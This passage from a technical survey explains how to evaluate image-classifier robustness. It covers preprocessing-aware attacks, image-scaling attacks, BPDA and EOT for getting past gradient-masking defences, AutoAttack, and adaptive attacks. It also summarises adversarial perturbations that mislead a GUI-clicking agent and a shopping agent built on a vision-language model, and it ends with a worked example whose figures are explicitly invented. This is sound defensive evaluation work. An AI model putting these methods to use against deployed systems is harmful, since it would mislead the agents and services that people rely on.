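An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can often work it out. Sitawarin and colleagues start with two nearly identical images that get different labels and guess a preprocessor. They then alter both images in ways the guessed preprocessor would erase. Both labels stay the same if the guess is right, and at least one will probably change if it is wrong. On public models hosted by Hugging Face, this took about 49 queries on average for a common resizing setup, 52 for an arbitrary crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 632 for an arbitrary resize to between 200 and 800 pixels. The attacker has to do this only once per system.

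Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack. Their results for large images support this. With bilinear resizing from 1024 pixels, the weakest informed attack, Sign-OPT, needed a change of 9.1, while the best uninformed attack needed 25.5. Cropping was an exception, as uninformed HSJA needed a smaller change (4.2) than informed Sign-OPT (5.8). For bilinear resizing from 256 pixels, the bypassing attack needed a larger change than an attack that ignored the resizing (6.1 compared with 5.1), because it minimises the change to the small image instead of the original. The second method needed a change of 3.4.

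Tuning could matter as much as knowing the preprocessor. On JPEG at quality 60, the informed HSJA needed a change of 22.2 with its default settings and 1.5 with its best ones. The uninformed version needed 9.2 with its own best settings, less than the informed version needed with its defaults.

None of these results come from AutoAttack or MI-FGSM. The attacks used only predicted labels, had L2 objectives and targeted a network with no defence, so the fourfold gap for bilinear resizing can't be used to estimate how far off AutoAttack's robust accuracy would be. A white-box attack that differentiates through t doesn't need trial and error to find which pixels matter, because the gradient is zero for the ones that t ignores. The results still support running an attack on f∘t and measuring its changes where the real attacker makes them. Square Attack is the component of AutoAttack most likely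 to be weakened in a similar way, since it would use queries on squares that the crop removes.

Test results can be misleading when the attack doesn't account for preprocessing. In a more recent example, *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click. Without preprocessing, its untargeted attack succeeded on 75.07% of images against one model and 72.93% against another. When the testers applied JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur, neither of which the attack had accounted for, the rates fell below 21% and 17%. The paper warns that this doesn't establish robustness to an attack that models the preprocessing. Defences that deliberately use preprocessing raise the same problem.

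### Attacks on the resizing step itself

An attacker can also exploit the resizing step. Quiring and colleagues study image-scaling attacks, in which a large image looks like a cat to a person but becomes a dog when the system shrinks it. The classifier then correctly labels the shrunken image as a dog, so the attack works even if the network is perfectly robust.

These attacks exploit the fact that resizing skips many pixels. If an image shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the resizing window is σ pixels wide, at most $(\sigma/\beta)^2$ of the pixels affect the result. Shrinking each side from 1024 pixels to 224 makes β about 4.6. Nearest-pixel resizing then uses less than 5% of the pixels, and bilinear resizing in OpenCV uses at most 19%. The attacker hides the second picture in the pixels that resizing uses and leaves the rest unchanged.

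Quiring and colleagues tested this on a VGG-19 network and asked 36 people what they saw in the manipulated images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the hidden picture once the image shrank by more than a factor of five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing, they always noticed it, because its wider window forces the attacker to change far more pixels. Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block, also gives strong protection.

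A small L∞ budget rules out this attack in its pure form. Nearest-pixel and bilinear resizing can't increase the largest pixel change, so with a budget of 8/255 the resized image would still show a cat. A test at that budget therefore doesn't cover a system whose attackers only need the image to look normal to a person.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) combines image-scaling attacks with ordinary adversarial examples and finds that most defences against scaling attacks then fail. This is plausible because the attacker has to hide only a small perturbation, not a whole second picture. The paper demonstrates the problem on a commercial image-analysis service. In Sitawarin and colleagues' untargeted HSJA test with bilinear resizing from 1024 pixels, Gao and colleagues' method needed a change of 5.7, slightly less than the bypassing attack's 6.0. In the targeted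 test, it needed 113.7, compared with the bypassing attack's 50.3.

### Changing the face detector

Before a face-recognition network compares two people, another model finds the face and the system crops the image around it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same recognition network for attacker and target and changed only the preprocessing. On 3,000 photographs of 300 people, they tested three attacks, including a version of MI-FGSM with a budget of 8 levels, 100 steps and μ = 1. An attack succeeded if the system no longer matched the altered photograph to the original person.

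These are some of MI-FGSM's success rates for different pairs of face detectors:

| Detector the attack used | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 69% | 98% |
| OpenCV | 93% | 100% | 90% |
| Centerface | 67% | 31% | 62% |

The LowKey attack dropped the most, from 100% to 22%, when the system switched to OpenCV's detector. Croft and colleagues highlight this 78% reduction. MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces in similar ways, and attacks transferred well between them.

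Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Croft and colleagues set a separate matching threshold for each system, which seems to have made the OpenCV system harder to evade. When MI-FGSM used MTCNN and the system used OpenCV, the average similarity between the altered and original faces was 0.36 and the success rate was 69%. With the detectors reversed, the average similarity was 0.37 but the success rate was 93%. The detector still had a large effect on similarity, which averaged −0.16 or lower when the detectors matched.

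The resizing method mattered much less, and switching between bilinear, bicubic and area resizing barely changed the similarity scores. These attacks included resizing and only got the type wrong, whereas the uninformed attacks tested by Sitawarin and colleagues ignored resizing altogether, so the two results don't conflict. Nearest-pixel resizing was the exception for MI-FGSM. Images built with it had a similarity of 0.87 even on a system with the same resizing, so the attack hardly worked, and Croft and colleagues don't explain why.

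Even an attacker who knows the detector can get the preprocessing wrong. In their main tests, Croft and colleagues reused the face crop from the original photograph. A real system would detect the face again in the altered photograph, and the perturbation slightly shifts the detected region. When they reran the same detector, average similarity rose from −0.16 to 0.00 for MI-FGSM and from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey, so both attacks became weaker. A white-box test that reuses the original crop therefore overstates the attack's strength.

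To make the attack less dependent on one pipeline, the revised version averages the loss at each step over nine versions of the preprocessing, five with different face detectors and four with different resizing. Starting from MTCNN, this raised MI-FGSM's success against the OpenCV system from 69% to 89%. It made the perturbation weaker on the matching MTCNN system, but success there stayed at 100%. The attack drew its detectors from the same software library as the target systems, so its average may have included the target's own detector. It has not been tested against a detector outside that library.

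## Defences that transform, randomise or optimise the input

Some defences consist of preprocessing each image by compressing it, adding noise to it or redrawing it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's perturbation before the image reaches the network. The network is often an ordinary one with no robustness of its own. These defences are hard to test because a high score can mean either that the preprocessing removed the perturbation or that it broke the gradients AutoAttack follows.

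### Compression and rounding

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block by the strength of its patterns, and rounds those strengths. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values to fewer levels. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes through either step.

Standard AutoAttack may stop with an error on such a system. If it runs, both APGD attacks and FAB receive zero gradients, so the final score is close to Square Attack's alone. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was about nine points higher under Square alone than under all four attacks together. Breaking that network's gradients without changing any of its answers could therefore add that much to its score, although every adversarial example would still work.

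MI-FGSM images built on a surrogate model avoid the defence's broken gradient. But if the attacker builds them without the JPEG step, compression may erase part of the perturbation. A low success rate then shows only that perturbations built without accounting for compression don't survive it.

A transfer test can still reveal that a white-box test was inadequate. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues point out that adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack must have been too weak.

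### BPDA

The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets around a broken gradient. Let t be the real transformation, f the network, and s a smooth function that behaves roughly like t. BPDA runs t forwards, so the network receives exactly what it would receive in use, and takes the slope of s on the way back:

$$\nabla_x J(f(t(x)), y) \approx \left(\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_v J(f(v), y)\,\Big|_{v=t(x)} .$$

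If t returns an image close to its input, the simplest choice for s is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The formula then reduces to the network's gradient, computed at the transformed image.

The defence in the earlier example rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. If the correct class leads by 5.7 − 10v when the network receives the value v, an original value of 0.52 rounds to 0.5 and gives a lead of 0.7. The true gradient is zero. BPDA with the identity treats the slope of the rounding as 1, so the attacker gets a nonzero gradient and raises the pixel value. The first three steps of 2/255 don't change the network's input, but the gradient keeps pointing the same way. The fourth step brings the pixel to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The lead falls to −0.3, and the network misclassifies the image within a budget of 8/255.

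An attack that used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes would have missed this, because the network would have received 0.551 instead of 0.6 and the correct class would still have led by 0.19. Athalye and colleagues found this version of the attack much weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

BPDA assumes that the slope of the stand-in s points in a useful direction, even if it is wrong in detail. Because each gradient is only approximate, the attack often needs more steps. Its strength also depends on the choice of s. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared several stand-ins using 50 iterations of APGD. On a thermometer-encoded network, robust accuracy was 18.5% with the identity and 3.7% with a small learned network. For JPEG, the identity worked best, because the learned stand-ins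 tended to overfit.

With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy at about 50% under the same perturbation budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because its designers had trained it against a weak attack. Another defence offered five image transformations, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and its designers had reported more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the strongest ones. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget the designers had considered.

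Checking that every step has a derivative doesn't rule out this problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end that is fully differentiable and still resists gradient attacks. BPDA can help there too, because it doesn't require the original step to be non-differentiable.

### Random transformations and EOT

Other defences change the image differently each time, for example by adding noise or by resizing it to a random size. Standard AutoAttack can then overestimate or underestimate the model's robustness. Each APGD step uses the gradient from one random draw, which may not be useful for the next draw, so the attack may miss adversarial examples. But the attack also saves any image that the model misclassifies even once. If the model misclassifies an unattacked image on 1% of draws, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. The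 tester should therefore reclassify each saved image several times with new random draws.

A transferred MI-FGSM image is made with the surrogate's gradients, so the target's randomness can't affect them. That randomness can still weaken the perturbation, and the same image may succeed on one pass and fail on the next. Testing each image once gives a noisy estimate of the average success rate and doesn't show whether some images always succeed or all of them sometimes do.

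Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead of the loss on one draw. If r stands for the random choices, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[J(f(t_r(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x J(f(t_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(f(t_{r_i}(x)), y).$$

Suppose a defence shifts the image to one of four equally likely positions, and the loss gradients for one pixel are 4, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0.25, so expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the pixel's value. An attack that uses the gradient from one random shift per step would lower it three times out of four.

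EOT requires that the attacker can sample from the same distribution as the defender, and that each draw has a usable gradient. If the random step is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA for each draw and then average the results. Maximising the average loss isn't guaranteed to make the network fail more often. In the example, raising the pixel increases the loss in one position and lowers it in the other three, so the average can rise while the network misclassifies the input in fewer positions.

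One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke this way resized an image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros to 331. Its designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and said that attacking many more was computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with an L∞ budget of 0.031, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

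The averaging may not have been necessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacked the same defence with ordinary PGD, using one draw per step, and succeeded on every image with 200 gradients, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. They found much the same for four other random defences, provided the attack took enough small steps. Over many steps, an iterative attack already averages over the randomness to some extent. EOT helped more when the randomness was strong. Against heavy Gaussian noise, 1,000 PGD steps with one draw each had a targeted success rate of 34.8%, while 100 steps with ten draws each reached 40.3% with the same number of gradients.

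### AutoAttack's rand version

AutoAttack's "rand" version uses a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging 20 gradients at every APGD step. With 100 steps and two losses, it computes 4,000 gradients for an image that is still classified correctly at the end. The version omits FAB because FAB's adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw in the defence can make the classifier correct again.

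Croce and Hein tested several randomised defences in 2020. For some they also ran a version of Square that kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. These are their CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five ResNets | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% |
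| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in again. JEM is a classifier that also learns what realistic images look like. The number in a name such as JEM-10 is how many noisy steps the model takes to adjust an image before classifying it.

JEM-10 has the largest drop in the table, from 47.6% to 9.92%. Croce and Hein obtained this result without averaging gradients. They attacked JEM-0 with the ordinary deterministic attacks and five restarts, then reused the same images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. The 9.92% is a valid upper bound on JEM-10's robust accuracy because those images do fool it. However, the images were transferred from a closely related model, so attacking JEM-10 itself might have lowered the figure further.

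JEM-10 kept 79.32% accuracy on images from Square and 63.07% on those from FAB, but only 11.69% on those from APGD on cross-entropy. If the defence had also broken its gradients, a tester relying on Square would have reported a very robust model. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* gives the same warning about random ensembles that mask their gradients.

### Why random preprocessing costs accuracy or protects very little

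Random transformations lower the network's accuracy, so defenders usually train it on transformed images to recover the loss. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection, because a network that makes the same prediction under every transformation behaves as if there were no transformation.

They prove this for a small case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier answers with the sign of the number, and an attacker can move the number by ε. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts everything upwards. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold up by 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the noise. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give:

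| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the noise seems to help until retraining and voting remove the gain. The last column multiplies that figure by clean accuracy to give robust accuracy over all inputs. By that measure the defence never helps in this example, because the noise lowers robust accuracy by about eight points and retraining and voting only return it to its original level.

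Experiments on real networks showed the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that chains together several random transformations, on ten ImageNet classes. Before retraining, the network lost accuracy and the attacks often failed. After retraining, clean accuracy was above 90% and attack success was close to 100%. They used at most six of BaRT's 25 transformations, so this isn't a complete test of the defence.

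The argument doesn't apply to randomised smoothing when a defender uses it to prove robustness, and Gao and colleagues accept that it remains useful for this. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image to certify that no small change to the image can alter the answer.

### Purification with a generative model

Purification defences use a generative model, trained on ordinary images, to turn an attacked image back into a plausible clean one. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image to which its model assigns a high probability. DiffPure and similar defences add noise to the image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

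Differentiating through such a process means going back through every step, and the gradient can vanish or explode on the way. It is also slow. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, timed a diffusion purifier with 200 denoising steps at 45.57 seconds for one pass over a rendered web page. AutoAttack's rand version would need 4,000 such passes for a page that survives the attack, or about 51 hours before counting any backward pass. Testers are therefore tempted to use fewer steps, fewer draws or a rough gradient, all of which can make the defence look better.

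Testing a defence on transferred MI-FGSM images takes much less computation, but the result may be very weak evidence of robustness. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, smoothing the gradient alone more than doubled MI-FGSM's success rate against DiffPure, and neither version of the attack took the purifier into account.

PixelDefend considered an attack through the whole defence impractical. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the purification step by using BPDA, replacing that step with the identity on the backward pass, since a purified image should look much like the original. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 46% to 9% with an L∞ budget of 0.031. For defences that run an optimisation loop, they suggest searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only such images,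 and then optimises z.

The same idea exposes a theoretical weakness in purification. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the nearest one its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. In practice the purifier was imperfect and altered them, so the BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits.

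Since 2023, attacks optimised through diffusion purifiers have lowered the robustness reported for those defences as well. Lin and colleagues' tests from November 2026 show how large the drop can be. They used an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, and asked it to pick a named product from five on a shop page. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change, to make the agent choose it. One attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. The other optimised the perturbation through the defence for 60 more steps, using BPDA for JPEG and averaging two draws per step for random defences. On 60 pages, the agent's accuracy was:

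| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attack accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4, a four-step diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The intervals are wide because there are so few pages. In the last column, for example, DC-4's runs from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues treat the diffusion purifiers' figures in that column as upper bounds. The attack used two draws per step, a tenth of what AutoAttack's rand version uses, so a stronger attack might well reduce them. The diffusion purifiers seem better than JPEG at this budget, but the 80.8% in the last row could reflect either real robustness or an attack weakened by the extra noise.

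### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack's software has automatic checks for models that the standard version may not suit. Ecosyste.ms, which hosts a copy of the documentation, dates them to September 2021. The main warnings are:

| Trigger | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The model gives different outputs for the same images | The defence is random, so the tester should use the rand version |
| Some images have a gradient of exactly zero | The gradient attacks have nothing to follow |
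| Square breaks images that survived the other attacks | The gradients may be misleading |
| The model computes gradients while it classifies | The defence optimises at test time |
| The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | The model returns probabilities instead of logits |

A warning from AutoAttack doesn't change the score, and the lack of one is only weak evidence that the score is right. BPDA with a badly chosen stand-in gives gradients that are useless but not zero, so it doesn't trigger the zero-gradient check. A defender can avoid triggering the randomness check by fixing the random seed, which makes the outputs repeat. A diffusion purifier would probably trigger the randomness check, but not the optimisation check, because it usually runs its network forwards only.

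### Thirteen defences and their adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen using only existing techniques. They conclude that the designers had the right tools but used them poorly, often by copying an attack that had worked on an earlier defence.

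ME-Net is an example of this. It deletes pixels from the image, reconstructs them with matrix estimation, a technique for filling gaps in a table of numbers, and classifies the result. The network was trained on many such reconstructions. It was originally tested with PGD and BPDA, using the identity as the stand-in, as well as with black-box attacks and two attacks that the paper introduced. Both new attacks did worse than plain PGD with BPDA, which suggests that neither suited the defence.

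Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ME-Net's designers had restarted PGD several times but had never averaged over the random masks. They first reproduced the original attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 200 steps, which left the ordinary version of ME-Net with 35% accuracy and the adversarially trained version with 50%. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the designers had trained the network against the weaker attack.

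They also checked why the attack had not reduced accuracy below 15%. BPDA with the identity assumes that the reconstruction looks like the original image, but on CIFAR-10 it looked much like the image with its pixels still missing. Differentiating through the mask exactly and using BPDA only for the reconstruction worked slightly worse. They then attacked the network without the preprocessing and could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network a little robust, so 15% was probably close to the true figure. A second version of ME-Net, with a slower reconstruction method, had 13% accuracy under the same attack.

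Mixup Inference failed for a similar reason. It blends the input with up to 15 other images and averages the network's answers. The original evaluation ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy, but averaging failed attacks doesn't produce a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients through all the blends at every step. This gave each step a better direction and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

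### Can a program design the attack?

AutoAttack's results on ME-Net seem to count against Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which they base on the fact that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack's rand version left the ordinary ME-Net with 18.2% accuracy, close to the 15% left by the hand-made attack, and the adversarially trained version with 26.3%, lower than the hand-made attack's 32%. The two teams may have tested differently trained copies, so the exact differences mean little, but an attack that averages over the masks needs no special insight into ME-Net.

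Other defences support Tramèr and colleagues' argument. AutoAttack only partly broke the k-winners network, while their own attack broke it almost completely. Five of the thirteen defences try to detect and reject adversarial images, and AutoAttack's losses don't account for rejection. A weak defence that AutoAttack can't break is also easy to build. A designer could take a model on which Square already fails and add a rounding step that stops the gradient attacks. BPDA would still break the defence.

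Yao and colleagues automated part of the process. Their program searches over attack algorithms and settings, loss functions, and changes to the model such as removing a layer or adding BPDA. It first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. Then it tries 64 candidate attacks on a small sample of images and keeps the most promising for larger samples. It repeats this search on the images the model still classifies correctly, until it has three attacks to run in sequence. An attack on an image counts as successful only if the resulting image fools the original model.

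They compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. For ten of them it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. For the other 14, the results were about the same, usually in less time. These are some of the robust accuracies:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 60.04% | 60.01% |
| The same with JPEG and distorted output scores | 60.72% | 60.04% |
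| The same with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Detector that rejects adversarial images | 77.64% | 26.87% |

Adding JPEG and the distorted scores to the adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy by 0.03 points under the search's attacks. Random rotation lowered it by about 18 points.

Yao and colleagues had to add BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on every non-differentiable defence. The largest gains also took extra computation. With the usual three attacks, the search left the detector with 39.54% robust accuracy, and it took eight attacks to reduce this to 26.87%. On an adversarially trained k-winners network, the search gained 1.35 points under the default time limit and 47.21 points under a longer one, but the longer attack ran for 38 hours, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

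The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Yao and colleagues say they automate only part of the process and people still have to invent new kinds of attack. For one detector, Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made attack reached 0%, while the search stopped at 3.07%. But many of the thirteen failures came from missed combinations of known techniques, which a program can find. A defender could reasonably run such a search before asking an expert, provided it can alter the preprocessing and has a loss that fits the defence.

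### An attacker who doesn't know the defence

Some defenders reply that real attackers rarely have this much information. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. They assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but knows nothing about the defence, because companies publish such models but keep their defences private. This plausibly describes many systems. Gao and colleagues also accept that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone who knows little about it and can send few queries.

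A result against such an attacker depends heavily on what the attacker prepares for. In another of Lin and colleagues' tests, the agent answered questions about photographs defended by JPEG compression at quality 20, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 66.9% against perturbations built to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95 reduced accuracy to 57.1%, although the attacker still didn't know which defence was in use. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that ordinary preprocessing is also hard to keep secret if the attacker can send queries.

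Liu and colleagues' results illustrate the limits of this kind of test. Their defence applies many transformations to an image and measures how the model's internal representation of it changes. The representations of attacked images tend to move in one consistent direction, so the defence pushes them further that way. It classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which Liu and colleagues explain by saying that an attack that starts from the true label leaves information about that label in the image. The defence therefore relies on a trace left by attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who did know could try to remove the trace or point it towards a wrong class, and the high score doesn't measure how well the defence would withstand such an attack.

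A robustness claim that covers only the less informed attacker can still be useful if it is explicit about that limit. Athalye and colleagues list what a threat model should specify as known to the attacker or secret: the architecture and weights, the training method and data, the random values or their distribution, and whether the attacker can query the model and what it returns. Anyone claiming robustness for a preprocessing defence should also name the transformations that the attack was designed to withstand, and report the result of an adaptive attack or say that nobody ran one. For Lin and colleagues' JPEG defence, a complete claim would include the 64/255 budget, the 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who knows the model but not the defence, and the 8.3% accuracy when the attack accounts for JPEG.

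*MissClick* reports its JPEG and blur tests well. It labels them as non-adaptive and states that the two transformations reduced the model's accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 4.95 percentage points.

Athalye and colleagues argue for a higher minimum, in which any convincing threat model should let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method.

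## Running both attacks on one model and reading the results

A tester who runs both AutoAttack and MI-FGSM on a model can use each to check the other. The following example shows a full evaluation, using an invented model and invented figures.

An online marketplace uses the model to sort sellers' photographs into ten product categories. The system accepts colour PNG files of 256 × 256 pixels, crops them to the central 224 × 224, divides the pixel values by 255, normalises each colour channel and passes the result to a ResNet-50. The company trained this network adversarially with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

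### Write down the threat model

The attacker uploads a PNG file in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 4 levels out of 255, and succeeds if the system chooses any wrong category. The attacker has the network's weights in the main test, but in a second test has no weights and cannot query the system.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the claim. An image that fools the system after a change of 6 levels is worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 4.

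The tester draws 1,000 images at random from the company's 10,000 test images and uses the same 1,000 in every run.

### Reproduce clean accuracy through the wrapper

The attack code calls the wrapper, a function that takes pixel values in [0,1], crops and normalises them, and returns the network's logits. The tester should measure clean accuracy through this function and from inside the attack code, because a separate script may process images differently. For this kind of test, Torchattacks includes a dummy attack called VANILA, which returns its input images unchanged.

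The wrapper classifies 820 of the 1,000 images correctly (82.0%), close to the 82.6% the company measured on all 10,000. The tester also compares the wrapper's prediction for each image with the deployed system's, and all 1,000 match. This is a stricter check, since two pipelines can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

### Run AutoAttack on the whole system

The tester runs AutoAttack's standard version on f∘t, the network together with its cropping and normalisation, at ε = 4/255. The number of correctly classified images falls as follows:

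| After this attack | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 820 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 526 |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 492 |
| FAB-T | 492 |
| Square | 492 |

Robust accuracy is 49.2%, and the attack success rate is 328/820, or 40.0%. AutoAttack prints no warnings, and Square breaks no inputs that the gradient attacks missed, so there is no sign yet of gradient masking.

### Run MI-FGSM from several surrogates

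Transfer depends heavily on the surrogate, so the tester uses three ResNet-50s. One has ordinary training, one has light adversarial training, and one was trained with the company's own method from a different random start. Each attack takes ten steps with μ = 1 and ε = 4/255.

The attacks fool the target on 13, 41 and 90 of the 820 images. The highest success rate, 11.0%, looks plausible for a robust target. Each surrogate also has the right clean accuracy.

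### Save the images, measure them and score them again

The tester saves every adversarial image as a PNG file, loads it again and subtracts the original. The largest change is 4 levels in AutoAttack's images, as intended, but only 2 in MI-FGSM's.

The MI-FGSM code had converted the images to a scale from −1 to 1 and applied ε there, which halved the real budget. The clean-accuracy check couldn't reveal this error, because ε has no effect on an image that the attack leaves alone. After the correction, the saved files have these success rates on the deployed system:

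| Surrogate | First run, real budget 2/255 | Rerun at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13 (1.6%) | 25 (3.0%) |
| Light adversarial training | 41 (5.0%) | 82 (10.0%) |
| Same defence | 90 (11.0%) | 164 (20.0%) |
| At least one of the three | 104 (12.7%) | 189 (23.0%) |

Scoring the files again also changes AutoAttack's result. The deployed system misclassifies 319 of the attack's 328 successful images, but rounding to whole levels undoes the other nine, so they no longer count as successes. The tester attacks the original photographs for those nine again, using BPDA to include the rounding, and seven of the new files fool the system, bringing the total to 326 successes.

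With a randomised model, the tester would have to score each file several times. Buntender's *AutoAttackFix* changes how AutoAttack selects adversarial images for such models.

### Take the worst case for each image

MI-FGSM fooled the system on three images where every white-box attack had failed. This brings the total to 329 and leaves 491 of the 1,000 images classified correctly, for a final robust accuracy of 49.1%.

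In symbols, let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the system is still correct on image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. With N images, robust accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single best attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend the left-hand side partly because it gives one number per defence. Otherwise, two papers can each report that their own defence is stronger by using different attacks.

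This formula assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks defended against reconstruction of their training photographs. On one network with a defence called MID, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 22.2% at an L∞ budget of 0.0025, and all four together reduced it to 13.9%.

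The MID network's answers probably vary from run to run, so the worst case over four attacks partly counts unlucky runs as well as any real differences between the attacks. The results at a much smaller budget suggest this. At 0.00001, about 1/400 of a brightness level, each attack alone left accuracy between 72.0% and 73.3%, while the four together left it at 57.4%. On the same network without the defence, the combined result was within 0.2 points of each attack alone.

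### Sanity checks

Carlini and colleagues list several tests that a correct evaluation should pass. The tester can do most of them by running AutoAttack on the invented model at several budgets:

| ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% |
| 1/255 | 75.4% |
| 2/255 | 67.1% |
| 4/255 | 49.2% |
| 8/255 | 19.8% |
| 16/255 | 2.1% |
| 255/255 | 0.0% |

Measured accuracy should not rise with ε, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. If it does rise, the attack has missed adversarial images that it could have found. Torp and colleagues report a small rise on a ResNet-18 with a defence called NegLS. APGD on cross-entropy left 81.4% accuracy at ε = 0.0025 and 81.5% at 0.031, although the second budget is about 12 times as large. At 0.031, targeted APGD left 0% and Square left 0.2%. NegLS makes a network overconfident on purpose, so the cross-entropy gradient had probably vanished.

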